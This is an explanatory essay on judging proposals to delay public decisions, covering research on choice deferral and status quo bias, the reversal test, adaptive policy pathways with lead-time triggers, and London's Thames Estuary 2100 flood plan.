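The four genuine cases were warning labels on saccharin, a decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease, limits on irradiated food, and the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. In the swine flu case, officials decided to vaccinate the whole population after an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic looked more likely. Others rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about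 a quarter of the doses had reached patients by the time massive outbreaks began.

About 40 million Americans received the swine flu vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, though still rare. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong given what officials knew at the time. Storing the vaccine would have been a good way to wait if officials could have distributed it quickly once signs of a pandemic appeared.

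A false alarm delayed the use of food irradiation in the United States. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation were 2.2 to 2.8 times its costs.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count does not establish this. They found that four of 88 complaints by critics met a strict test, which does not measure the share of precautionary rules that proved unnecessary. If all the undecided cases turned out to be harmless and met the other requirements, the share of complaints that met the test would rise from under 5 per cent to nearly 40.

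The definition also affects the count. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects that it leaves out scares that led to no regulation, and that "high confidence" is the authors' subjective judgement. One such scare was the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. No government restricted the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. False alarms may also be harder to notice than missed hazards, because nobody can point to the people a banned product would have helped.

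The two volumes show that waiting for proof can cause great harm, and the review shows that many supposed false alarms were not false. Neither gives the probability that a new warning is right, so a regulator still has to judge each warning on its own evidence.

### A checklist for a proposal to wait

Anyone judging a proposal to wait can ask:

1. What will people know later that they do not know now, and by what date? "More research" is too vague. "The hydrologists will report on the river's flow in five years" is specific enough to test.
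2. Which result would change the decision? If none would, the information is no reason to wait.
3. Will the information arrive if nobody acts? If it won't, the choice is between acting now, running a pilot and giving up the idea.
4. Could a pilot supply the information at an acceptable cost? The cost includes any permanent damage the pilot does, and the results have to apply at full scale.
5. What might become impossible during the wait? The chance that matters is the chance of losing an option in the case where people would want to use it.
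6. What harm will build up in the meantime, and who will bear it? The people who ask for more time may not be the ones who remain exposed.
7. How quickly could people act after bad news? A stored vaccine is little help if it takes longer to distribute than the disease takes to spread.
8. How large is the loss that waiting would avoid, compared with what it would give up?

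## Telling justified delay from avoidance

People also put off decisions when they expect to learn nothing useful from waiting, often because choosing is unpleasant. An official who does this will usually say the matter needs more study, as will an official with a good reason to wait. Psychologists can tell avoidance from justified delay in experiments, because they control what people stand to gain by waiting.

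### How a second good option can delay a choice

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they wanted a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. One group of 121 students read that the shop had a popular Sony player for $99, well below its usual price. Of these students, 66 per cent said they would buy the Sony and 34 per cent said they would wait to learn more about the models. Another 124 students read that the shop also had a top-of-the-range Aiwa player for $169. In this group, 27 per cent chose the Sony, 27 per cent chose the Aiwa and 46 per cent chose to wait.

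If someone would rather buy the Sony than wait, a second bargain beside it gives them no obvious reason to change their mind. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, suggest that people look for a reason to justify their choice, and that they lack one when two attractive options have different strengths. When the second player was an inferior Aiwa for $105, only 24 per cent of 62 students would wait. Conflict between the options therefore seems to matter more than the number of options.

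The CD study is fairly weak evidence by itself. Chance alone would produce a 12-point gap between groups of this size about one time in twenty, and the second bargain may have suggested that good deals were easy to find. Tversky and Shafir avoided the second problem in an experiment with real rewards. They paid 80 students $1.50 each to fill out a questionnaire. Half could exchange the money for a metal pen worth a little over $2, and 75 per cent of them did. The other half could exchange it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens of similar value, and only 47 per cent did. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023) has since reopened the question of how conflict affects delay.

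The water authority could make the same mistake. Its members might prefer either a reservoir or a recycling plant to rationing, yet go on rationing for years because they cannot choose between the two. Practice at weighing the options may help them decide. People defer more when options are close in attractiveness, but Dhar (1997) found that this effect weakened after participants had practised making monetary trade-offs between the options.

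### Physicians and legislators

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, tested whether experts behave the same way. They posted hypothetical cases, and 287 Ontario family physicians, 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, and 41 members of Ontario's parliament replied. Each person received a version with either two options or the same two plus a third.

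A group of family physicians had to decide whether to start a new medication for a patient with hip pain. When one drug was available, 72 per cent prescribed it, but when two similar drugs were available, only 53 per cent prescribed either. A group of legislators read about health spending and had to decide whether to close a hospital. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, they were more likely to keep every hospital open when there was a second one they could close instead.

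Later studies of physicians did not confirm the result. In *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) gave a similar case to 192 physicians in Indiana. The physicians were about equally likely to prescribe a drug whether they had one to consider (54.5 per cent) or two (56.0 per cent). Those who did not supervise medical students put off treatment more often when there were two drugs, but a difference within one subgroup only weakly supports the original finding.

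Altinger, Maher and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in which 402 American physicians decided two hypothetical cases, one of them an updated version of the hip case. The physicians replaced the current plan in 44 per cent of decisions when they saw one alternative, and in 62 per cent when they saw two or more. Choosing at random would also lead to more switching when the list was longer, but three or four alternatives had no more effect than two. The alternatives were similar anti-inflammatory drugs, so physicians may have taken several together as a recommendation.

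An extra option therefore doesn't reliably make physicians keep the current plan. The evidence about politicians is even weaker, because it comes from a single survey with a response rate of only 32 per cent. About 20 legislators read each version, so one person's answer could move the result by five percentage points. Redelmeier suggested at the time that the number of competing proposals might help explain why health care reform had failed in Congress the year before. That is possible, but party politics, lobbying and many other factors could also explain the failure.

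### The pull of the present arrangement

Delay usually leaves the present arrangement in place, and many people favour that arrangement because it is already there. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical choices, including one between four ways to invest inherited money. The neutral version presented all four investments as new choices, while in other versions most of the money was already in one of them. An investment was more popular when most of the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans, although the trouble of switching could explain part of that.

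*Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions in two online experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. It found support for the bias in three of the four.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied a related tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. In a 1990 study, they asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some children. Anyone who wants to minimise deaths should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people demanded a much safer vaccine, and the most they would accept was, on average, about 5 deaths in 10,000. Some said they would be more responsible for deaths from the vaccine than for deaths from the flu. People showed the same reluctance when they imagined setting policy for many children.

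In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated this omission bias from status quo bias by describing cases in which doing nothing would lead to a change. People still tended to prefer doing nothing. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the vaccination studies had not established a general bias, and Baron and Ritov defended their conclusion the next year. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung and colleagues found a moderate effect overall, stronger for judgements of blame than for decisions. The finding about blame may be more important for a public body, since officials who expect blame for acting have a reason to delay even if they have no bias themselves.

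People are also more likely to defer a choice when it seems important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports this effect in seven experiments, including one in which deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The exception was a choice with one clearly dominant option. Policy dilemmas are important and have no dominant option, so an official's strong urge to wait is not evidence that waiting will help.

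### The cost of keeping every option open

The opposite mistake is to give up too much to keep an option open. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied this using a computer game with three doors leading to three rooms. In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. A click inside any room paid 3 cents on average, and a click on another door paid nothing. For some players, the other two doors shrank with every click and disappeared for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

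Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They gave up 14 per cent of the profit they could have made by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8 per cent. Shin and Ariely point out that this was not necessarily irrational, because players had to explore the rooms to find out what each room paid.

In a second experiment, with 105 people, some players learned in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average. Players with more information switched less, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. According to a press account on Dan Ariely's website, players kept reopening doors even when each switch carried a cash fee. The last experiment gave initial evidence that they disliked losing an option more than they wanted flexibility.

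The stakes were only a few dollars, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a government would waste. But the game suggests that whenever the authority pays to keep an option open, it should ask in which future it would use that option. If it renews its rights to a third dam site every year and nobody can describe a future in which it would build there, it is probably paying only to avoid losing the option.

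Keeping a choice reversible can also make people less happy with it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) asked photography students to choose one of their own prints to keep. Only some were allowed to swap it over the next few days. Those students liked their prints less, although students had predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference. In another of their studies, most people wanted the chance to change their minds even though it made them less satisfied.

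This is a poor argument against reversible policy, because the authority needs to correct its mistakes more than it needs to feel content. It does suggest setting fixed review dates, so that members do not reopen the decision every week.

### When the public punishes deliberation

Officials may also delay, or hide that they are making a decision, because of how others will judge them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a trade-off "taboo" when it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as cost, and "tragic" when it sets two sacred values against each other. A sacred value is one that people think nobody should exchange for money.

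In a 2000 study by Tetlock and four colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a liver transplant for a young boy named Johnny. In the taboo version, the hospital could either save Johnny or keep about $1 million for other needs. In the tragic version, it could save either Johnny or another child. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it hard and took a long time.

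In the taboo version, people thought best of an administrator who quickly chose to save Johnny. They thought less of one who made the same choice after long deliberation, and least of one who deliberated and then kept the money. In the tragic version, they thought better of an administrator who took his time, whichever child he saved.

An official who openly compares lives with money can therefore lose the public's trust even by making the choice the public wants. This gives the official a reason to make the comparison in private, call it a technical review, or present it as a tragic choice. Presenting it as a tragic choice may be honest, since other patients' lives are at stake if the $1 million would pay for intensive care nurses. One way to check is to ask the official which programme would receive the money, and confirm later that it did.

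If an official hides the trade-off, outsiders cannot correct a mistaken estimate or object to the value the official put on a life, and people who discover the comparison later have reason to be angry about both the comparison and its concealment. The official could instead publish the general rule before any named person depends on it. People will still be offended, but the official will not have to defend the rule for the first time in front of Johnny's parents.

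Tragic choices create a different temptation, which is to delay in order to win approval. In Tetlock's study, people approved of longer deliberation even when they had no evidence that the administrator had learned anything from it. A minister who announces another inquiry into whether to flood the valley may gain credit for taking the village seriously, even if the inquiry can't change the decision.

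### What laboratory choices show about governments

These experiments show that people sometimes delay, or stay with what they have, even when the experimenter has removed most practical reasons to do so. They do not show how often governments do the same, or that any particular delay is a mistake. Most participants made a single choice, alone, with little at stake. Governments have advisers and opponents, and a minister who waits until after an election may be calculating well, though for the wrong purpose.

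Experience may weaken some of the effects. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes*, an experiment on health insurance, status quo bias faded when people made the same kind of decision again. This is more reassuring for a body that sets a water tariff every year than for one that builds a dam once in fifty years. Expertise does not guarantee consistency either. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* (2025) finds that clinicians, like laypeople, often chose between patients in ways that conflicted with their own stated preferences.

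Accountability could reduce avoidance or increase it. Redelmeier and Shafir thought the bias they found was often mild in medicine, partly because physicians can consult colleagues. But Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1994 that accountability made people more attached to the status quo when change would create victims. Their participants played regulators deciding about a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Public officials often face such choices, so outside scrutiny alone may not prevent avoidance.

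The experiments are therefore more useful for raising questions about a delay than for explaining it. Anyone who calls a delay "status quo bias" still has to show that the officials had no good reason for it.

### Three questions for a delay

Anyone judging a proposal to wait should ask what people will know later, by what date, and which result would change the decision. These questions also help to expose avoidance. An official who calls the dam "too important to rush" hasn't said what information the delay would provide. If the authority says it is waiting for river measurements, someone can check that the instruments are in place and working.

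People often pay for information that would not change their decision. In another 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54 per cent would buy it, as would 57 per cent of those told they had failed. But of those told the result was due in two days, only 32 per cent would buy at once, and 61 per cent would pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew.

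Some students may have wanted the holiday only if they passed, or only if they failed, and the news was useful to them. But Shafir and colleagues conclude that many paid for news that would not affect their choice, because they wanted a definite reason for the holiday, either to celebrate or to console themselves. An online replication by Ignazio Ziano and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern.

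Before commissioning a study, the authority can test whether it is avoiding the decision. Each member privately writes down what they would do if the river proves healthy and what they would do if it is drying up. If nearly every member would do the same thing in both cases, the study is not a reason to wait. If their answers differ between the two cases, the written record will make it harder for them to ask for another study when the result arrives.

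A set date makes repeated postponement visible, and the authority should also say what it will do if the study is late. But a tight deadline has a drawback. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found across five studies that time pressure made people less likely to defer high-conflict choices, partly because they relied more on simple rules that don't let an option's strengths make up for its weaknesses. The authority should therefore agree on its criteria well before the deadline, so that members don't have to invent a rule under time pressure.

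If the answers are unclear, two changes to the question may expose the real obstacle:

- Remove one of the options. If members would build the reservoir if there were no recycling plant on the list, and would build the plant if there were no reservoir, they already agree that rationing is worse than either. They should then wait only if learning which project is better is worth more than the delay costs.
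- Reverse the default. Suppose the dam will go ahead on 1 January unless the authority votes to stop it. If members would not vote to stop it, but would not vote to start it either, they are probably avoiding responsibility for acting.

A delay can fail these tests and still be justified. The authority might be waiting for a neighbouring city to agree to share the cost and not want to reveal this during the negotiations. It can still give an auditor its reasons and a date in confidence. Haste can also be avoidance, since a quick decision ends an uncomfortable argument, so it helps to ask people who want to act at once what they would lose by waiting.

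### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). People who object to changing some quantity in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If they think that would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than slightly higher or lower ones. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

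Suppose the authority must leave 50 million litres of water a day in the river for the fish. Its members oppose raising this to 60 because the city needs the water, and lowering it to 40 because fish would die. Both objections may be sound, but together they imply that 50 is about the best figure. If biologists found that fish start to die below 50 and gain little above it, that would explain why. If an engineer chose 50 in the 1960s, when the city was half its present size, it would be a coincidence if the figure were still right.

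Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, for people who say the change itself is the problem. Suppose a farm upstream starts taking 10 million litres a day, and the authority repairs its leaking mains so it can take 10 million less and keep the flow at 50. Later the farm closes and the flow rises to 60. If the members would now leave it at 60, they do not think 60 is worse than 50. They may still have been right to oppose the original increase, but only because of the drawbacks of making the change.

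Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to favour the status quo. Change has costs, and its effects are often less certain than those of an arrangement that has lasted forty years. People may also have bought houses or planted crops because they expected the present rule to continue. The test allows for such reasons but requires people to state them, so that others can ask how large the costs are and whether they are temporary.

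The test can mislead when the changes are irreversible. An authority might refuse both to build the dam and to sell the site because it is waiting for the hydrologists' findings, and either step would prevent it from using them. Its refusal can then look like attachment to the status quo. Waiting for the findings justifies the delay only until the hydrologists report.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a deeper objection, though not to this test in particular. He argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat more valuable. On this view, the villagers aren't making a mistake if they refuse to exchange their village for a slightly better one, even if they would also have refused the exchange had they started in the other village. Not everyone accepts this, and Cohen himself did not think that preserving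 existing value always takes priority. His argument also supports some parts of the status quo much more than others. It gives the authority a reason to hesitate before flooding an old woodland, but hardly any reason to keep a figure of 50 million litres in a permit.

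## Keeping options open and deciding in advance what to watch

If the water authority has a good reason to wait, it still has to decide what to do in the meantime and what would end the wait. It can settle both with an adaptive plan, which fixes the first steps, lists the later alternatives and specifies which observations will trigger a switch between them.

### Building an adaptive plan

The authority first finds the point at which its present policy fails. Suppose its existing sources can supply 100 million litres of water a day in a dry summer, and peak summer demand is now 85 million. If peak demand grows by 1 million litres a day each year, the policy fails in 15 years. At twice that rate it fails in seven and a half years, and at half that rate in 30. Nobody knows which year it will be, but people who disagree about growth can still agree that the policy fails when peak demand reaches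 100 million litres a day.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, define an adaptation tipping point as the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. They call the date when those conditions arrive the action's "sell-by date", and estimate it by simulating the action in many possible futures. They think the date only has to be roughly right, for instance 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. But if planners need something that takes 30 years to build, they have to start in 10 years to be ready for the earliest date, or in 20 to be ready for the average.

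The authority then lists what could follow the present policy. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the alternatives like a metro map, with a line for each action, a terminus where the action stops working, and stations where planners can change to another line. In their illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then change to one of four actions. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action C does too, except in one scenario where planners have to change again. Action B fails after about another five years. The map shows nine routes, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects. A ranking of single actions might make B look cheap, because it would leave out the cost of the action that must replace it.

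The authority can next take cheap steps that keep the alternatives available. It could repair its mains, which saves 10 million litres a day and fits with any later choice, and keep new buildings off the dam site. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of early step. Mitigating actions reduce harm that the plan will probably cause, such as finding villagers new homes before the authority needs the valley. Hedging actions guard against uncertain harm, such as signing a standby contract with a neighbouring city. Seizing actions take a likely opportunity, such as buying a farm in the valley when the owner retires. Shaping actions make success more likely, such as raising the summer tariff to slow the growth of demand.

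The authority also chooses indicators, which are quantities it watches to tell which future is developing. The number of days of rationing is a poor indicator, because rationing starts only after the policy has failed. Peak summer demand changes sooner. Applications to build new houses change sooner still, but they are less reliable because some of the houses will never be built.

For each indicator, the authority sets a trigger, the value at which a stated action must begin. An example is "apply for permission to build the dam when peak demand averages 88 million litres a day over three summers". "Reconsider the dam if demand grows quickly" is too vague, because nobody can tell when it applies or what has to happen. The action need not be a new project. In the scheme Haasnoot and colleagues describe, a trigger can lead planners to defend the plan without changing it, correct it, take advantage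 of good news, or reassess the whole plan because its main assumptions no longer hold. The authority needs that last possibility because its other triggers concern demand, and a chemical spill that closed the river would not set them off.

Finally, the plan has to name who measures demand, who publishes the figure, and who decides by a fixed date with money already set aside. It also helps to specify what happens if they do nothing. For example, the auditor could publish the figure each October, and the application for permission could go in 90 days later unless the board votes to stop it.

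### What flexibility costs

The authority can buy flexibility in several ways, each of which leaves something unprotected.

| Method | What it costs | What it fails to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Time, and a small version of any harm | People affected by problems that appear only at full scale or after many years |
| Staged building | Lost economies of scale, and stronger foundations for the later stages | Whatever the first stage destroys |
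| Reserved land | The price of the land or the income it could have earned | The money, skills and public consent needed to use the site |
| Sunset clause | Lawmakers' time, and certainty for people who rely on the law | A good law that lapses by accident |
| Rules that an agency can update quickly | Some public scrutiny and predictability | Anything people have already built or released under the old rule |

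Reserving land can also damage what people wanted to save. If the villagers know the authority may flood the valley in ten years, they will not repair their roofs and nobody will buy their houses. The village could be half empty by the time the authority decides, which would make the dam look less harmful than it is.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so the law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But lawmakers can renew a law out of habit. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. It renewed or re-enacted the law for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent one. An expiry date does not produce evidence by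 itself, so the clause is more useful if the law also funds an evaluation that finishes before the vote.

Rules that officials can update quickly work best when people disagree about numbers rather than aims. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and members have moved several phase-out dates earlier. But when a national agency can change its rules this quickly, a new government can loosen them as easily as the previous one tightened them.

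### How lead time sets the trigger

A trigger has to come well before the failure it is meant to prevent. How far before depends on the lead time, which is the time between the decision to act and the moment the action takes effect. Suppose flood defences fail once the sea has risen by 500 mm, the sea rises by 8 mm a year, and new works take 20 years. The sea will rise by another 160 mm during the works, so they must start at 340 mm:

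trigger = failure level − (yearly change × lead time) = 500 − (8 × 20) = 340

If officials waited until 480 mm to start replacing the old defences, they would have two and a half years left, and the new defences would be seventeen and a half years late. Starting at 340 mm would avoid that delay, though it may look premature because the old defences would still have a third of their margin left.

The calculation assumes that the sea rises at a constant rate and that officials monitor it continuously. If the sea is rising by 8 mm a year when the works start and the rate increases by 0.2 mm every year, it rises by 200 mm in 20 years, so the trigger falls to 300 mm. If officials check the level only every five years, it may pass the trigger just after a review, so they need to allow 25 years instead of 20. That alone also lowers the trigger to 300 mm. Together, the two problems lower it to about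 240 mm, less than half the failure level.

Suppose the city's dam would take 12 years to build. If demand grows by 1 million litres a day each year, the trigger for starting the dam is 88 million. Demand is now 85 million, so the authority has three years to decide. Repairing the mains would lower demand to 75 million and give it 13 years. But if demand grows by 2 million a year, the trigger is 76 million, which the city has already passed, and even with the repairs the authority would have only six months. A recycling plant that takes six years to build would have a trigger of 88 million at that faster rate, so after the repairs the authority could wait six and a half years before starting it. A slightly worse option with a short lead time can therefore be worth keeping, because it gives the authority longer to learn.

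Quantities that double need much earlier triggers. Suppose an invasive mussel is growing in the city's intake pipes, its mass doubles every four months, and the pipes block at 80 kg per square metre. Fitting filters takes a year. The mass will double three times in that year, so the authority must order the filters at one eighth of the danger level:

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) = 80 ÷ 2³ = 10

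When an inspector finds 10 kg, the mass has grown by only 5 kg in the last four months. The pipes will block in 12 months, but a straight-line projection from that growth gives 56. If the inspector comes once a year, the mass may have passed the trigger almost a year earlier, so the safe trigger is 80 ÷ 2⁶, or 1.25 kg. An error in the growth rate also matters more here. If the doubling time is three months, an authority that acts at 10 kg has only nine months left, and the mass will be twice the danger level when the filters arrive. The same arithmetic applies to triggers in AI developers' safety policies if the measured capability grows this way.

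### False alarms and missed warnings

An early trigger leaves enough time to act, but it also leads to more unnecessary action. Suppose the authority will build the recycling plant if the river is drying up. One summer in five is dry when the river is healthy, and one in two when it is drying up. The authority counts the dry summers over five years and starts building the plant when the count reaches a set number.

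| Dry summers needed to start the plant | Chance of a false alarm if the river is healthy | Chance of missing the change if the river is drying up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 3% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 81% |

No number of dry summers makes both errors small. The best trigger depends on the cost of each error and on how likely the river is to be drying up in the first place. If an unnecessary plant costs 20, a missed warning costs 50, and the chance that the river is drying up is 40 per cent, a trigger of two dry summers has the lowest expected cost, at 6.9, compared with 8.7 for one and 10.7 for three. If the chance is only 10 per cent, three is better than two, because most alarms would be false.

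The authority can reduce both errors with more data. If it watches for ten years and starts the plant after four dry summers, the chance of a false alarm is 12 per cent and the chance of a miss is 17 per cent. But this takes five more years, which it may not have.

The authority can also split the response into stages. If design and planning permission cost 3 of the 20 and take half of the lead time, the authority could begin them after one dry summer and decide about construction later. A false alarm at the first trigger would then waste 3 instead of 20. This works only if the first stage leaves the choice open, but a design team with a budget and a minister's support tends to become an advocate for the project.

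### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has had an adaptive plan for tidal flooding since 2012, when the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence in England, published the first version with its partners. The tidal defences protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of how the estuary changed over the plan's first decade.

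The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, is open most of the time. Upstream, riverside walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide that would overtop the walls. Downstream, where the barrier gives no protection, the walls have to be high enough to hold back storm tides.

The agency projects that from about 2070 the barrier will no longer give the required protection against storm tides. It may become unreliable sooner, because a higher sea means more closures, which leave engineers less time for maintenance. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the upstream walls delays the loss of reliability, since the agency can then let higher tides through.

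The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for what comes next:

- upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four areas of marsh that would store flood water (two options)
- build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with one set of gates (two options)
- build at either of those sites with two sets of gates, and locks for ships (two options)
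- convert the existing barrier to two sets of gates with locks

The first four options have similar balances of costs and benefits. The agency cannot justify the three options with locks on current projections, but it expects to need one of them by 2120 whatever it chooses now. It therefore has to consider how each of the first four could later become a barrier with locks.

The plan fixes the heights of the defences and changes only the dates. Some upstream walls, for example, must be raised by about 50 cm in the first stage and by up to another 50 cm in the second. If the sea rises faster, the agency brings the deadline forward. Engineers and councils can therefore prepare designs that will not go out of date with the next climate projection.

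The agency checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of flood defences, barrier closures, the number of people at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. In 2021 the agency reported that the sea at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, close to what the plan had assumed. The share of defences in their target condition had fallen from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent in about five years, just below the 98 per cent goal.

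Other indicators were harder to interpret. Over 30 years, 93 per cent of the measures of river flow had gone up, but the agency could not say whether the change was lasting. The barrier had closed more than ten times a year in only three of the years since it opened, including 50 times in 2013–14. A trigger based on a single year's closures would have gone off that year, although the agency found no statistically significant increase over the whole period. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that deals with this by simulating many possible combinations of tides, storms, river flows and forecasting errors, which gives planners a range of future closures instead of a single projection.

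The Environment Agency updated the plan in 2023, after this review. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and other pages on the plan describe the changes to the dates.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future of the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
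| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

Accelerating sea-level rise, the reason the Environment Agency gave in a press release, only partly explains the earlier milestones. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), which set out the proposed changes, notes that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan had anticipated. The agency brought the upstream deadline forward because it expected more closures and had adopted a higher projection and a higher estimate of today's ordinary high tides. It brought forward the date for choosing a barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval, in effect raising its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream works from 5 years to between 10 and 15. An adaptive plan should therefore monitor lead times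 too.

Keeping the options open is expensive because, until the Environment Agency chooses one, it needs rights to land for all of them in an estuary where demand for land is very high. It has marked out areas of interest covering 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan up to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate. The increase is due to inflation, defences that are deteriorating faster than expected and better knowledge of the system.

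False alarms also count towards the limit of 50 closures, because the agency closes the barrier as a precaution when it is unsure whether a tide will reach the threshold. Its projections assume that by 2040 it will forecast every high tide to within 20 cm. If it can't, it may have to raise the upstream walls earlier. Closures against river floods in west London count towards the limit too, and the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* warns that continuing them at this rate would leave the barrier too unreliable for its original purpose. The plan proposes to end them by 2035, which would increase flood risk for the people who now benefit from them.

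### How the Thames plan compares with the pathways method

Haasnoot and colleagues cite the Thames plan as an example of this kind of planning. In both their approach and the Thames plan, planners start from the conditions under which a defence fails and then consider what could replace it. But Haasnoot and colleagues take their triggers from another method, in which reaching a critical value sets off a specified action. The Thames planners mostly use a projection to turn each failure level into a calendar date, subtract the lead time, and recalculate at the next review.

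Dates are easier for councils and builders to work with than millimetres at a tide gauge, and they allow for future acceleration. However, a date is only as reliable as the projection behind it, and a wrong one can stand until somebody recalculates it. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had anticipated. According to the report, closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

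If all these figures are right, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030 rather than by 2040. The official plan still gave 2070, and the agency told the newspaper it was assessing its options. The agency published a summary of its next monitoring review the same month.

Critics had already questioned the timetable. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a repost of a newspaper article, one expert was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and eventually raised the walls. Another, Cloke, criticized the "wait-and-see attitude" and pointed out that the first barrier was completed 31 years after the 1953 flood. Construction began only in 1974, so about 21 of those years went on deciding, designing and preparing. If preparation took that long again, the cheapest way to gain time would be to finish planning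 before anyone knows when construction must start.

The agency would probably reply that it was right not to choose earlier, because it favoured two options in 2012 and by 2023 several others looked about as good. That is a real benefit of waiting, but it doesn't justify waiting until 2040 if the barrier has to be ready in 2055.

A single case can't prove that adaptive planning works, because London has no second estuary run on a fixed plan for comparison. Haasnoot and colleagues quote this objection, and tested their method on a simulated Rhine delta in the Netherlands instead. A simulation can show whether a pathway would keep the water out, but not whether a minister would pay for the next stage on time.

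### The record of monitoring in practice

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American environmental, health and safety programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge, and found only a few. Officials have since discussed applying this approach to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that covered self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

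The best-known American example is the air pollution law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed the deadline, but because the deadline is in the law, campaigners have been able to sue and get a court to set a new one.

Fisheries have a longer and more discouraging record. Since the 1970s ecologists have promoted adaptive management, in which managers treat a policy as an experiment and learn from its results. Carl Walters, a founder of the approach, reviewed its use in 2007 in "Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?" He knew of more than 100 attempts, in fisheries and elsewhere, and counted most as failures because nobody carried out the experiment. The few programmes that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring.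 He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

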